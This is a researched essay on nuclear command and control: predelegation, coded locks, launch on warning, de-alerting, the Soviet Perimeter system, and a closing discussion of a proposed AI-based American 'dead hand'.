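If any two of six people could together order a nuclear response, the group would be more likely than the president alone to survive an attack and be able to respond, and less likely to act on a false alarm, but only if their failures were independent. One bomb on Washington could kill several of them, and one false display could mislead them all. They would also need time to contact each other, and most of them would not hold elected office.

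Requiring a second person's consent makes a wrongful order much rarer but nearly doubles the chance that no order comes. This is a serious objection if missiles are already on their way, but a weak one if the president wants to use nuclear weapons first. Feaver describes these two cases as the military waking the president and the president waking the military. Davis would require independent consent for first use, perhaps from the defence secretary or congressional leaders, and several bills now before Congress would restrict first use in other ways. Opponents can reply that the United States deliberately leaves open whether it would use nuclear weapons first, and that a publicly known veto might make its threats to defend allies less convincing. That argument is about deterrence and does not depend on a missile's thirty-minute flight time.

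### Eisenhower's permission in advance

President Eisenhower tried to prepare for the possibility that a president would be dead or unreachable during an attack by predelegating authority, or granting it in advance. In April 1956 he allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. Predelegation was easier to justify for defensive weapons because they had to be used quickly to be effective and would explode mostly over American and Canadian territory, which made them less likely to widen a war.

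Eisenhower then gave some commanders advance permission to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The declassified instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) cover attacks on the United States and major attacks on its forces abroad. They applied only if there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him, and only until someone could reach him or his successor. The commanders included the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe.

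Eisenhower worried about the wording of the instructions. He thought that giving such authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top officers to read them. But the instructions generally did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, the commander there could have started a nuclear war on his own authority.

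In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the existing instructions in place. Under standing orders code-named Furtherance, an attack in which the president died or disappeared would bring a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing these orders. Johnson allowed a response against either country alone and ruled out using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack.

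Predelegation has a weakness that no wording can remove. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander who is to act after Washington has been destroyed must hold everything needed to issue a convincing order. The same commander could therefore issue one before then, and the crews below could not tell the difference.

Knight-Boyle writes that the United States abolished predelegation, apparently in 1992, when NORAD lost its authority to use low-yield defensive weapons. Feaver and Geers say that the public does not know whether any of it remains. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). Feaver and Geers's view is safer, since Eisenhower's predelegation instructions stayed secret for more than twenty years.

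### Locks and keys

Coded locks, known as permissive action links, limited what a person holding a nuclear weapon could do with it. Kennedy wanted them because the United States had spread nuclear weapons among its NATO allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, he and Bundy stopped further deliveries until plans for the locks were under way.

In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible purposes for a lock. It could stop a single deranged person, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, or defeat a group that had seized the weapon. Wiesner thought the available locks would work well against a single deranged person and would deter unauthorised use by troops, but could not fully defeat a group that had seized the weapon. Kennedy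 chose the broadest of five programmes, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

Control of a locked weapon depends on who has the code. Wiesner stressed that any level of command could hold it. If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapon could have it, and the weapon would be as ready as it was without the lock. If a distant headquarters kept the code, the weapon would be safer, but firing it would depend on a message getting through. Wiesner did not think this had to cause much delay, since headquarters could send the code wherever it could send an order to fire.

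The Minuteman missiles show that a lock may give little control over who can launch a weapon. Blair (2015), who had served in their launch centres, wrote that until 1977 the crews' unlock code was eight zeros, already set on the panel. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch the missiles, but Blair's evidence is stronger. According to a 1973 manual, the switches were normally set to zeros, and the launch checklist had no step for changing them. In 1977 the Strategic Air Command removed the code from the launch centres and put it in the launch order itself, largely to save money on crews by letting one of the two officers sleep on duty.

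The code now arrived with the launch order, so crews lost only the time it took to enter it. But they could no longer launch without a code from their superiors, so destroying the higher command posts would do more to prevent a launch than before. Missile submarines could still physically fire without an outside code until 1997.

The two-person rule protects against a different failure, a crew that acts without orders. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account, that both members of a missile crew must turn their switches together to cast one launch "vote", and that the missiles need votes from two crews. Several launch centres can also override one that tries to block a properly authorised launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if the centres cannot. The rule thus serves both *always* and *never*, and it adds only seconds because the crews are already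 on duty. It does not protect against a valid order from a mistaken president, which every crew would receive.

### Keeping the centre alive

The United States also tried to make its command posts harder to destroy. From 1961 the Strategic Air Command kept a plane called Looking Glass in the air at all times, with a general on board. A separate fleet of converted Boeing 747s stood ready for the president. These planes could send orders to submarines by trailing radio antennas several miles long.

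In 1985, enemy missiles could target a command plane on the runway but not in flight. Ashton Carter calculated that a missile from a submarine just off the coast might arrive within ten minutes. The crew needed several minutes to board, start the engines and take off, and the president also had to reach the plane. Looking Glass avoided this problem by always being in the air, but its general could lawfully launch only on an order from a surviving leader or on authority given in advance.

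The Pentagon began building the World Wide Military Command and Control System in the early 1960s. Pearson's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (2000) describes it as a system of sensors, command posts, computers and communications networks meant to give national leaders reliable control over forces everywhere. If it had worked as hoped, a president could have had complete information and the means to act on it, with much less need to delegate authority.

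After some twenty years, even enthusiasts for the US military command system judged it less than effective. In the late 1970s, after a long series of failures, the Pentagon invited about thirty academics, including anthropologists and sociologists, to help. One difficulty was deciding what "survivable" meant. Some parts of the system needed to work only in peacetime, while others had to last through a nuclear war, and the Pentagon could not afford to protect them all equally. Even in the mid-1980s, when the Reagan administration had made command a priority, only about a tenth of spending on strategic forces went to it.

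### Three other nuclear states

Britain relies entirely on missile submarines for its nuclear force. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each submarine, who may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister holds the authority to fire, which passes to the crews only after the prime minister's death. However, the missiles have no locks that need a code from shore, so the crews are able to fire even in peacetime, and Britain has to trust them completely. After an attack, the crews can take days to establish what has happened, because an enemy cannot easily find a submarine at sea.

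Missiles could cross the border between India and Pakistan in about ten minutes, and the two countries have responded differently to this short warning time. India reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to its civilian leaders and plans to retaliate after an attack. Pakistan says its central command authority controls all its weapons. But it has built short-range nuclear missiles to stop an Indian invasion, which would be of little use unless troops could fire them before being overrun. Early in a war, Pakistan would therefore probably have to give those troops the ability to fire them.

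Both countries have the same few minutes of warning, so warning time cannot explain the difference between them. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, points to whether a stronger enemy is nearby, how much the government fears threats at home and how independent its army is. Pakistan faces a stronger neighbour and has a very independent army, both of which would favour delegation. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, warns that passing weapons down the chain of command early in a crisis can lead to nuclear use even if neither side has crossed the other's red lines.

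### Does short warning favour central control?

Truman took control of the bomb when no other country had one. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to prepare for war, so the president's sole authority cannot have been a response to short warning. Officials only later began to justify that authority by the need for speed.

When Soviet bombers shortened the warning time, Eisenhower passed authority to order a nuclear response down to military commanders, because he could not be sure of receiving a warning and sending an order in time. Later presidents took that authority back, even though missiles had cut the warning time from hours to minutes. They could do so partly because sensors and communications had improved. Short warning therefore seems to favour central authority only if the centre can stay in contact with its forces, which an attacker would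 try to prevent.

A government that cared only about speed would give the decision to a general already on duty at a command post, or to a computer, rather than reserve it for the president. In Blair's timeline, six minutes pass between the warning teams' report and the point at which the president can begin to decide. The general could skip most of those minutes. For a submarine missile with a fifteen-minute flight, this would leave roughly one minute to decide instead of a shortfall of five minutes.

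Short warning times favour collecting the reports in one picture. An officer with a single radar, like the one that reported a missile off Oregon in 1979, has little time to check whether other sensors have detected the same thing. But several command posts can share that picture, so a country can get this benefit without giving one person the decision. The reasons for giving it to one person are Truman's: restraint, democratic control and the ability to stop.

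The reasons for central authority are good, but it means an enemy has only one person to kill, and that person has very few minutes to decide. The usual remedies are to launch before the attack arrives, to delegate the decision, or to prepare an automatic response, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system. Each takes some of the decision away from the leader who was supposed to make it.

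Davis would relieve the pressure by assuming that retaliation can wait many hours, long enough to find a successor and deliberate. He would ban predelegation and launching under attack, except as options during a high alert. The exception is hard to avoid because an attack is most likely during a high alert, but that is also when officers would most readily believe a false alarm.

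## Launching before the attack arrives

A country that fires its missiles on warning can retaliate even if the attack then destroys its silos or kills the leader who gave the order. But the missiles have to leave before the warheads land, so each minute officers spend checking the warning uses up time that the launch needs, and the leader may have to choose before anyone can be certain. Without a plan to launch early, officers could keep looking for evidence until the warheads landed or failed to appear.

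For the United States, nearly all of this pressure comes from the land-based missiles. Chambers and colleagues point out that submarines on patrol are very hard to find and that bombers can leave their bases. Missile silos cannot move, and the United States has the sensors to detect an incoming attack on them and the communications to order a launch before it arrives.

### From a briefing to the war plan

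On 3 June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, then a member of President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, told the president that infrared sensors could detect Soviet missiles as they took off (National Security Archive, 2019). The warning would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before the attack reached them. Wiesner doubted the value of missile defence, which may have made an early launch look more attractive.

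A year later the planning staff of the National Security Council raised an objection that has persisted ever since. Missiles, unlike bombers, were "irrecallable", and the planners questioned whether American doctrine would allow anyone to fire them on the basis of a warning system alone. They wanted a reliable bomb alarm, a network of sensors that would report actual nuclear explosions. Burr reads this as tacit support for retaliating only after the first warheads had landed.

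Robert McNamara appears to have opposed launch on warning, although he assured a senator in a 1961 letter that there was time to do it. The letter described what the forces could do rather than what he wanted them to do. When General Bernard Schriever argued that a new warning satellite would make launch on warning possible, McNamara was reportedly furious and said the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs". The story rests on one witness's later recollection, but it is consistent with McNamara's refusal to deploy the satellites in August 1962, which he made partly because hardened silos had reduced the importance of early warning.

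In 1968, Strategic Air Command planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the American silos to keep the missiles from launching while heavier weapons were on their way. They considered launching on warning the best military response but "politically unacceptable".

Soon afterwards, Senator Albert Gore Sr. and other opponents of missile defence suggested launching on warning as another way to save the Minuteman force. President Nixon's White House, which wanted the defences, prepared to call this dangerous and irresponsible. A briefing paper for Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, noted that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false. The new warning satellite might produce only one false alarm a year, but that would still mean about four in a presidential term.

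In 1970 Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary then negotiating arms control with the Soviet Union, saw three choices if the silos became vulnerable. The United States could build the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or move its missiles to sea. He thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but admitted the country might be forced into it.

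Harold Brown, another member of the negotiating team, argued the other side that same year. He said an attack on the silos would become "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition if the Soviet Union had to consider that American missiles might leave before its warheads arrived. Brown wanted the capability to launch early without a doctrine that committed anyone to using it. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, replied that this capability could push one side or the other into acting too soon in a crisis.

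At a meeting in December 1975, Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials saw an advantage in keeping Moscow unsure whether the United States had such a policy. Brent Scowcroft, who had succeeded Kissinger as national security adviser, added that it did no harm to appear irrational to the Soviets in this respect.

By 1978 Brown was Secretary of Defense, and his analysts told him that a credible ability to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence by making Soviet leaders uncertain, but that it was a poor way to preserve the missiles in a real war. A president could decide in a few minutes, they wrote, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Brown's department treated the option as an interim deterrent while the silos remained vulnerable. The option entered the war plan on 1 October 1979 as an attack by Minuteman missiles alone.

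William Odom, who had listened to a false alarm two days after that, asked his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to have the option withdrawn. He gave three reasons. The warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. The planners had aimed the missiles at some conventional forces and at Soviet silos, which would be empty by then. And if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, explosions from the first wave would destroy many of the warheads in the second. Brzezinski probably did not pass the memo on.

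The false alarm of 9 November, a few weeks later, bears on Odom's first reason. The displays were wrong, as he might have feared, but sensor data disproved them within minutes. His point about the targets has held up better, because even with perfect warning the president would have had to hurry to fire at empty missile silos.

President Reagan's 1981 nuclear directive made the vagueness official policy. The United States would not rely on launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond. Bombers had to be ready to take off on warning. During the 1980s the option in the war plan grew to include bombers and submarine missiles.

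A Pentagon report from the middle of 1981 suggests that much of the American threat to launch before an attack arrived was bluff. In one scenario, Soviet submarine missiles would hit the command system three and a half minutes after the first of them broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures made it possible to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. The threat could still deter the Soviet Union as long as Soviet leaders did not know that the United States might be unable to carry it out.

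### Soviet, Russian and present American policy

There is much less evidence about Soviet policy. According to the National Security Archive's account, Soviet planners of the late 1960s and early 1970s considered striking first, launching on warning and retaliating after an attack, but their early warning was too poor for a quick launch. President Carter later received a report that up to 70 per cent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to fire in about three minutes.

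That speed does not prove that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, found that its missiles could launch two and a half to three minutes after withstanding a nuclear strike. Missiles that launch quickly are useful for retaliating after an attack lands as well as before. Podvig concluded in 2019 that the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture, whereas Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, thought launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the sensors improved.

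Russia has since been more open. Remarks by President Putin in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russia would strike back on warning. Its published nuclear doctrine, last revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that permit but do not require nuclear use. China may be adopting a similar policy. Gebara (2026) told Congress in April that China was shifting towards an "early-warning counterstrike" posture.

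The United States keeps the option of launching before an attack arrives, but according to Chambers and colleagues, administrations of both parties have had a policy of not relying on it. This difference between capability and policy explains much of the dispute over whether American missiles are on "hair-trigger alert". Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, observes that critics who use the phrase are right that the United States can launch this way, while officials who reject it are right that policy is not to rely on doing so. Ford, a former American official responsible for nuclear nonproliferation, takes seriously Blair's reply that official policy may not matter much, because a president who believes the command system will collapse under attack will be under great pressure to launch while it still works.

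The formal policy is unlikely to change soon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, considers the 2018 review of nuclear policy sufficient. He is leading a less formal review of strategy, and in August he warned that a regional nuclear war was a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). If he is right, the option to launch on warning is meant for the less likely of the two.

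### How sure a president would have to be

*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) sets out four possible outcomes, depending on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. Two of these are disasters that better policy could prevent: launching in response to a false attack and failing to respond to a real one. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, has watched many exercises in which uncertainty was high, and he thinks the second is also a serious risk.

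These outcomes lead to a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, M the cost of a mistaken launch, and W the cost of waiting, meaning how much worse off the country would be for not having launched at a real attack. Launching early is worthwhile only if

p × W > (1 − p) × M, which means p ÷ (1 − p) > M ÷ W

The left side of the second expression is the odds that the attack is real. These odds must exceed the harm from a mistaken launch divided by the harm from waiting.

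W covers only what the silo missiles could have achieved and the surviving forces could not. Including the destruction caused by the attack itself would overestimate W, because launching on warning does not stop any warhead already in flight. W would be larger if the silo missiles destroyed weapons that the enemy was holding back for a second attack, and small if they hit empty silos, as Odom expected.

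To see how survivable forces change the answer, suppose that keeping the full power to retaliate is worth as much as avoiding a mistaken nuclear war. This assumption is generous to the case for launching early. The loss from waiting is then the share of this power that the attack would destroy.

| Power to retaliate lost by waiting | Odds required | Probability required |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 to 1 | 50% |
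| Half | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| A tenth | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| A hundredth | 100 to 1 | 99% |

In the earlier illustration of false alarms, a satellite warning confirmed by an independent radar on an ordinary day was 98 per cent likely to be real. That would be enough to justify launching for a country that stood to lose a tenth of its ability to retaliate, but not for one that stood to lose a hundredth. If one in a hundred of the satellites' false alarms had a cause that also affected the radar, the probability would fall to 16 per cent, and none of the countries in the table should launch.

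A country can lose a larger or smaller share of its power than of its weapons. One with hundreds of warheads safe at sea may give up little by losing its silos, since those warheads could already destroy most of what it would want to threaten. But the warheads at sea count only if someone can still order their use. Blair estimated that in the early 1970s at least twice as many US weapons would have survived an attack as the United States could have controlled afterwards. On that estimate, waiting for the attack to arrive would have meant losing much more power than a count of submarines would suggest.

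The rule also leaves out Brown's argument, because it applies only once a warning has arrived. The main benefit he claimed comes earlier, when an enemy decides not to attack because the silos might be empty. A government could want that benefit and still be wise never to launch. But the enemy can work this out too. The strategist Herman Kahn suspected that quick-reaction schemes were a façade in which "the buttons are not really connected", because the danger of accidental war was too great.

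Each side's plans also affect the other side's decision to launch. American strategy has long required *damage limitation*, the ability to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible before they can be used. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this encourages Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis. Under the rule, they stand to lose more by waiting, so they need less certainty before they fire. Colby reportedly wants to emphasise damage limitation less, which could make a mistaken Russian or Chinese launch less likely without any change to their warning systems.

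### Silos, submarines and bombers

Making the silos harder to destroy, as McNamara preferred, is one way to reduce the risk of waiting. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike. It also cites an analysis that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. Each Minuteman now carries a single warhead, so an attacker who aims two warheads at every silo uses two warheads to destroy at most one.

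Ford is less hopeful and writes that accurate missiles long ago eroded confidence in silos. How many silos would survive an attack depends on how many of the attacking missiles would work and how close they would land. Nobody has ever fired hundreds of missiles at hundreds of silos, so a president would have to rely on estimates and could reasonably doubt them.

Submarines avoid the problem because the attacker does not know where to aim. Moving everything to sea was the safest of Nitze's three choices for avoiding a hasty launch. The main objection is that communicating with submerged submarines during a nuclear war is difficult. The United States once planned a network of buried transmitters for this purpose, called Sanguine, but abandoned it because the growing number of Soviet warheads could probably have destroyed it. But there is an argument for keeping the silos. Chambers and colleagues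 note that without them, an enemy could attack most of the remaining American forces by hitting a small number of bases. Silos spread over thousands of square miles would absorb enemy warheads even if the United States never intended to fire from them early.

Launching bombers is the clearest way to gain time, because they can be recalled. But the United States took its bombers off constant alert in 1991, and Winnefeld warns that they make up only a small part of its striking power and might not survive or stay in contact. Launching them could also alarm the other side. Falcone and colleagues suggest leaving them on the ground when a warning is doubtful, to avoid making the crisis worse.

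Some engineers have proposed making missiles recallable too, by fitting them with radio-controlled devices that would destroy them in flight. Soviet submarine missiles carried similar devices, in case they strayed off course soon after launch. An enemy who discovered the signal could use it to destroy missiles launched in a real retaliation. The other side's satellites would also detect the launch, and its leaders might fire back before learning that the missiles had been destroyed.

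### Taking missiles off alert

*De-alerting* means making it physically impossible to launch within minutes. The mildest version is a safety switch inside each silo that crews would have to reset by hand. A stronger version would remove the guidance units from submarine missiles, and the most thorough would store all warheads separately from their missiles, so preparing them for launch would take days. If missiles cannot be launched during a thirty-minute warning, the president has no reason to decide within that time whether to launch them.

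Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied the false alarms, supports de-alerting because it would remove the need for speed and give people time to correct mistakes. Nuclear command is an organisation with many parts that can affect each other in unexpected ways, and its steps follow each other too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. Sagan thinks accidents in such a system are eventually bound to happen, and that adding more safeguards can make it harder to understand.

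Ford takes this danger seriously but considers it one of two. He calls the risk of deliberate nuclear use Type A and the risk of use by accident or false alarm Type B. Measures against one can increase the other. Missiles that cannot launch quickly are less likely to start a war by mistake, but they may look easier to destroy, which could make a deliberate attack more tempting.

The danger would be greatest when a crisis began and both sides started to put their weapons back on alert. Suppose one side needs twelve hours and the other twenty-four. For half a day the faster side could attack an opponent whose missiles were not ready, and both would know this beforehand. Each would therefore want to start early and would see the other's preparations as a threat. Ford compares this with 1914, when the European powers hurried to mobilise because it was too dangerous to be last.

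He thinks inspection would not solve the problem. If each side could see the other's weapons clearly, it would notice the first move at once and join the race. If it could not, it would suspect cheating and might secretly keep some missiles on alert. Chambers and colleagues add that crews who no longer had to be ready every day would lose practice and make more mistakes when ordered to prepare.

These objections are strong against plans that would take every weapon off alert. A submarine that had to return to port for its warheads would be an easy target, even for conventional bombs, so such plans would sacrifice the force best able to wait. The objections are much weaker if only the silo missiles come off alert and the armed submarines stay at sea, because the winner of a race to prepare silo missiles would still face retaliation from the submarines. Attackers could be certain of finding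 missiles in the silos, which would reduce deterrence somewhat, but this should matter little to anyone who considers the submarines a credible deterrent.

A joint agreement on silo missiles would be hard to reach, however, because Russia depends on its land-based missiles more than the United States does. The United States has also shown little interest in acting alone. The Obama administration considered de-alerting in 2010 and rejected it, citing the danger of a race to put missiles back on alert. Congress had prohibited the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert in 1996, and the ban was still in force when Burr wrote in 2001.

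Ford would keep the missiles ready to launch but reduce the reasons to fire them. A limited missile defence would let a president wait out a warning of one or two missiles, like the one Russia received in 1995. He concedes that a defence able to stop a large attack could tempt its owner to strike first. He also favours sharing warning data. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre for this, but disputes over matters such as legal liability delayed it for years.

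He mainly proposes a command system that can survive an attack, because it would make waiting less risky without making anyone's weapons look vulnerable. He thought this had become more feasible as the number of warheads fell. The American war plan reportedly covered about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 and 2,500 ten years later. His argument would weaken if arsenals grew again, and China's is growing now.

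### Deciding after the warheads land

Waiting for an explosion would remove almost all doubt about whether an attack was real, as planners recognised in 1960 when they asked for a bomb alarm. Blair objected that waiting does not account for the damage the explosions would do to the command network. The president might know for certain that the country was under attack but be unable to respond.

Winnefeld proposes an option he calls *decide under attack*. After an uncertain warning, the president would order a response to begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers and any surviving silo missiles. If no warheads landed, communications would still be intact and the president could cancel the order. If warheads killed the president, the order would stand. A president who survived could change the response after learning more about the attack. An enemy could not prevent retaliation by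 striking Washington, and the president would not need to fire within minutes.

This removes much of the conflict between Ford's two kinds of risk, because it promises retaliation without requiring speed. It would still allow a mistaken war if a false warning, an order to respond, and a failure to cancel that order happened together. Winnefeld considers this combination extremely unlikely. Falcone and colleagues, who support the idea, admit that an enemy might try to cause all three by feeding false signals into several warning systems and then cutting communications.

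A rough calculation shows how much the safety of a delayed launch order depends on being able to cancel it. Suppose that a president would order an immediate launch in response to one serious false warning in ten. If the order were delayed instead, and cancellation failed one time in a thousand, the chance of a mistaken war would fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. But a delayed order would feel safer to give, and if the president gave one after every such warning, the chance would be 1 in 1,000, which is still a large improvement. If an attacker who had faked the warning could also block the cancellation one time in ten, the chance would then be back to 1 in 10.

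The delayed order also changes what submarine commanders must do when they hear nothing from Washington. Under present rules they may not fire, but under Winnefeld's they must carry out the order if they have already received it. He stresses that a president would have made the decision and that nothing about it would be automatic. But if the president died after giving the order, the attack could go ahead with nobody left able to stop it.

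## Automatic and semi-automatic retaliation

A president who delays the order to retaliate must still survive long enough to give it. A government can remove this requirement by arranging for retaliation to begin even after an attack has killed every leader who could have ordered it.

Herman Kahn took this idea to its limit in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, where he imagined a doomsday machine, a device able to destroy all human life, buried deep underground and connected to a computer. If sensors across the United States registered, say, five nuclear explosions, the computer would set the device off. Kahn described the machine to show what was wrong with it. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, certain to act, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. The machine met most of these requirements, some of them better than real weapons did, but nobody could control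 it. Any deterrent may fail, and a government would then want to limit the damage, but the machine made its threat certain by removing that option.

### How Perimeter works

The nearest real counterpart is the Soviet system Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, which began as a solution to a communications problem. In the early 1970s, according to Missilery.info, a website on Soviet missiles, planners feared that an enemy could jam the links between the General Staff and the missile crews. They proposed a command missile with a powerful radio transmitter that would broadcast the launch order to the other missiles as it flew. According to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich was later assigned to perfect the system, which was having problems, and it went on combat duty in 1985.

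*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the fullest recent account. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for such an order and allowed a reserve command post to issue one under set conditions. The table combines Podvig's account with *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* by Blair (1993), who interviewed people who had designed and operated the system, and a Daily Kos (2009) interview with a writer on the subject.

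| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The preliminary command goes out during a crisis | The political and military leadership |
| Checks | The reserve post looks for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the leaders and the General Staff | Seismic and other sensors, and the duty crew |
| Order | The post sends the launch order to the command rockets | Three or four officers in a deep bunker, with disputed freedom to refuse |
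| Relay | The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order | Automatic |
| Launch | The nuclear missiles leave their silos and mobile launchers | Automatic, bypassing the local crews |

Blair describes what he believed was a rehearsal on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The General Staff, in a simulated war room in Leningrad, had sent part of the unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, which ordered the launch of a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a large missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. The exercise showed that the relay worked, but it is weak evidence of how anyone would have decided whether to launch in a war.

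Perimeter was also part of a wider system for keeping the leaders themselves in command. A Russian report translated by the website Russian Defense Policy describes three airborne command posts, which would have carried the supreme commander and the most senior defence officials in a crisis.

### Whether anyone built the fully automatic version

Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. But even in his account, a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" at the radio station.

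The best evidence against a fully automatic version is an internal Soviet document from 1985, which Podvig published in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". He is unlikely to have written this if Perimeter, which entered service that year, was already fully automatic. The writer interviewed by Daily Kos says Soviet planners drew up a version without the men in the bunker, then dropped it as too risky. Podvig concludes that the command system never operated in the automatic mode.

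Some of the disagreement comes from using "automatic" for both the decision to launch and the transmission of the order. Podvig accepts that missiles could leave their silos without any action by the local crews. The transmission would then be automatic, but someone would still have to decide to send the order.

It is less clear how much the officers in the bunker would decide. In 2006 Podvig called Perimeter just a communication system, but in 2025 he wrote that the operators' degree of autonomy was unknown. Officers trained to work through a checklist and send the order when every box is ticked might exercise little judgement, though they could still notice something the checklist left out or refuse to send the order.

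Perimeter probably still exists. In 2016 the division at Yur'ya, one of twelve in Russia's missile forces, operated the command missiles (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2016). Viktor Yesin, who commanded those forces in the 1990s, has since said that the system works and has been improved. These accounts don't show whether Russia has changed the crew's role.

### Why a dead hand might slow a decision

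*Hitting the Books*, Engadget's extract from a book on artificial intelligence, attributes Perimeter to a perceived need for speed. Podvig's account suggests that it also let Soviet leaders wait. After sending the preliminary command, they would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch, and they could still have chosen not to retaliate. Because the preliminary command launched nothing, it was fairly easy to send on a doubtful warning.

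Perimeter reduces the harm from waiting, so under the rule for launching early, a leader would have to be surer that an attack was real before launching. Suppose again that keeping the full power to retaliate matters as much as avoiding a mistaken war. Suppose also that an attack would destroy a tenth of the missiles and have an even chance of stopping any order from getting out. Waiting would then reduce the power to retaliate by 55 per cent on average, and a leader should launch once the attack was 65 per cent likely to be real. If Perimeter cut the chance that no order got out to 5 per cent, waiting would reduce that power by only 14.5 per cent, and the leader should hold fire until the probability reached 87 per cent.

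This is a good argument for a semi-automatic system that acts only after explosions. But it is based on the design of the procedure, which cannot show how a frightened leader would have used it.

### Secrecy, accidents and escalation

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but has not yet told anyone about it when the crisis begins. Belyakov saw the same problem and proposed notifying the adversary when the system was switched on. According to Podvig, however, the Soviet Union never tried to explain the basic principles of its nuclear command procedures to the United States.

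A secret system can still give the leaders who own it a reason to wait, because it reassures them, but it cannot deter an adversary who does not know it exists. American planners who knew nothing of Perimeter might have attacked Moscow to prevent retaliation and triggered it instead.

The system's checks are harder to trigger by mistake than a missile warning, since sunlight on clouds cannot shake the ground or cut a telephone line. But the checks are not independent, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether an accident or the work of a third country, could trigger the sensors and cut off contact with the leadership at once. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. A machine with only those checks would have treated it as a war. Keeping the system switched off in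 peacetime reduces this danger, but Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch clearly increased in a crisis, which is when leaders would switch it on.

Automatic or semi-automatic retaliation also means losing control over escalation. In Blair's account, the command rockets transmit orders for a massive salvo, so a limited attack that happened to kill the leaders could bring an unlimited response. Seismic sensors can detect that a bomb has exploded but can't identify who sent it, so the response could hit the wrong country. There might also be nobody left to negotiate an end to the war. Predelegation, which Blair called the American version of the doomsday machine, has some of the same dangers, but a general who receives new information can change course.

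### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider an automated response system based on artificial intelligence. They argued that new weapons were leaving the president too little time. They quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and warned that stealthy cruise missiles could escape detection.

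They listed three other options. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing an attack. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, in the hope that equal danger would push them into arms control. Under the fourth option, the president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, decide which of these fitted and direct the forces to carry it out.

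Lowther and McGiffin hedged this proposal more than their article's title suggests. They wrote that artificial intelligence was "no panacea", that it might ease the time problem only "to a small degree", and that nobody could train it on repeated nuclear wars as engineers had trained a program on games of Go. They added that they cared less about which option the country chose than about whether it faced the problem.

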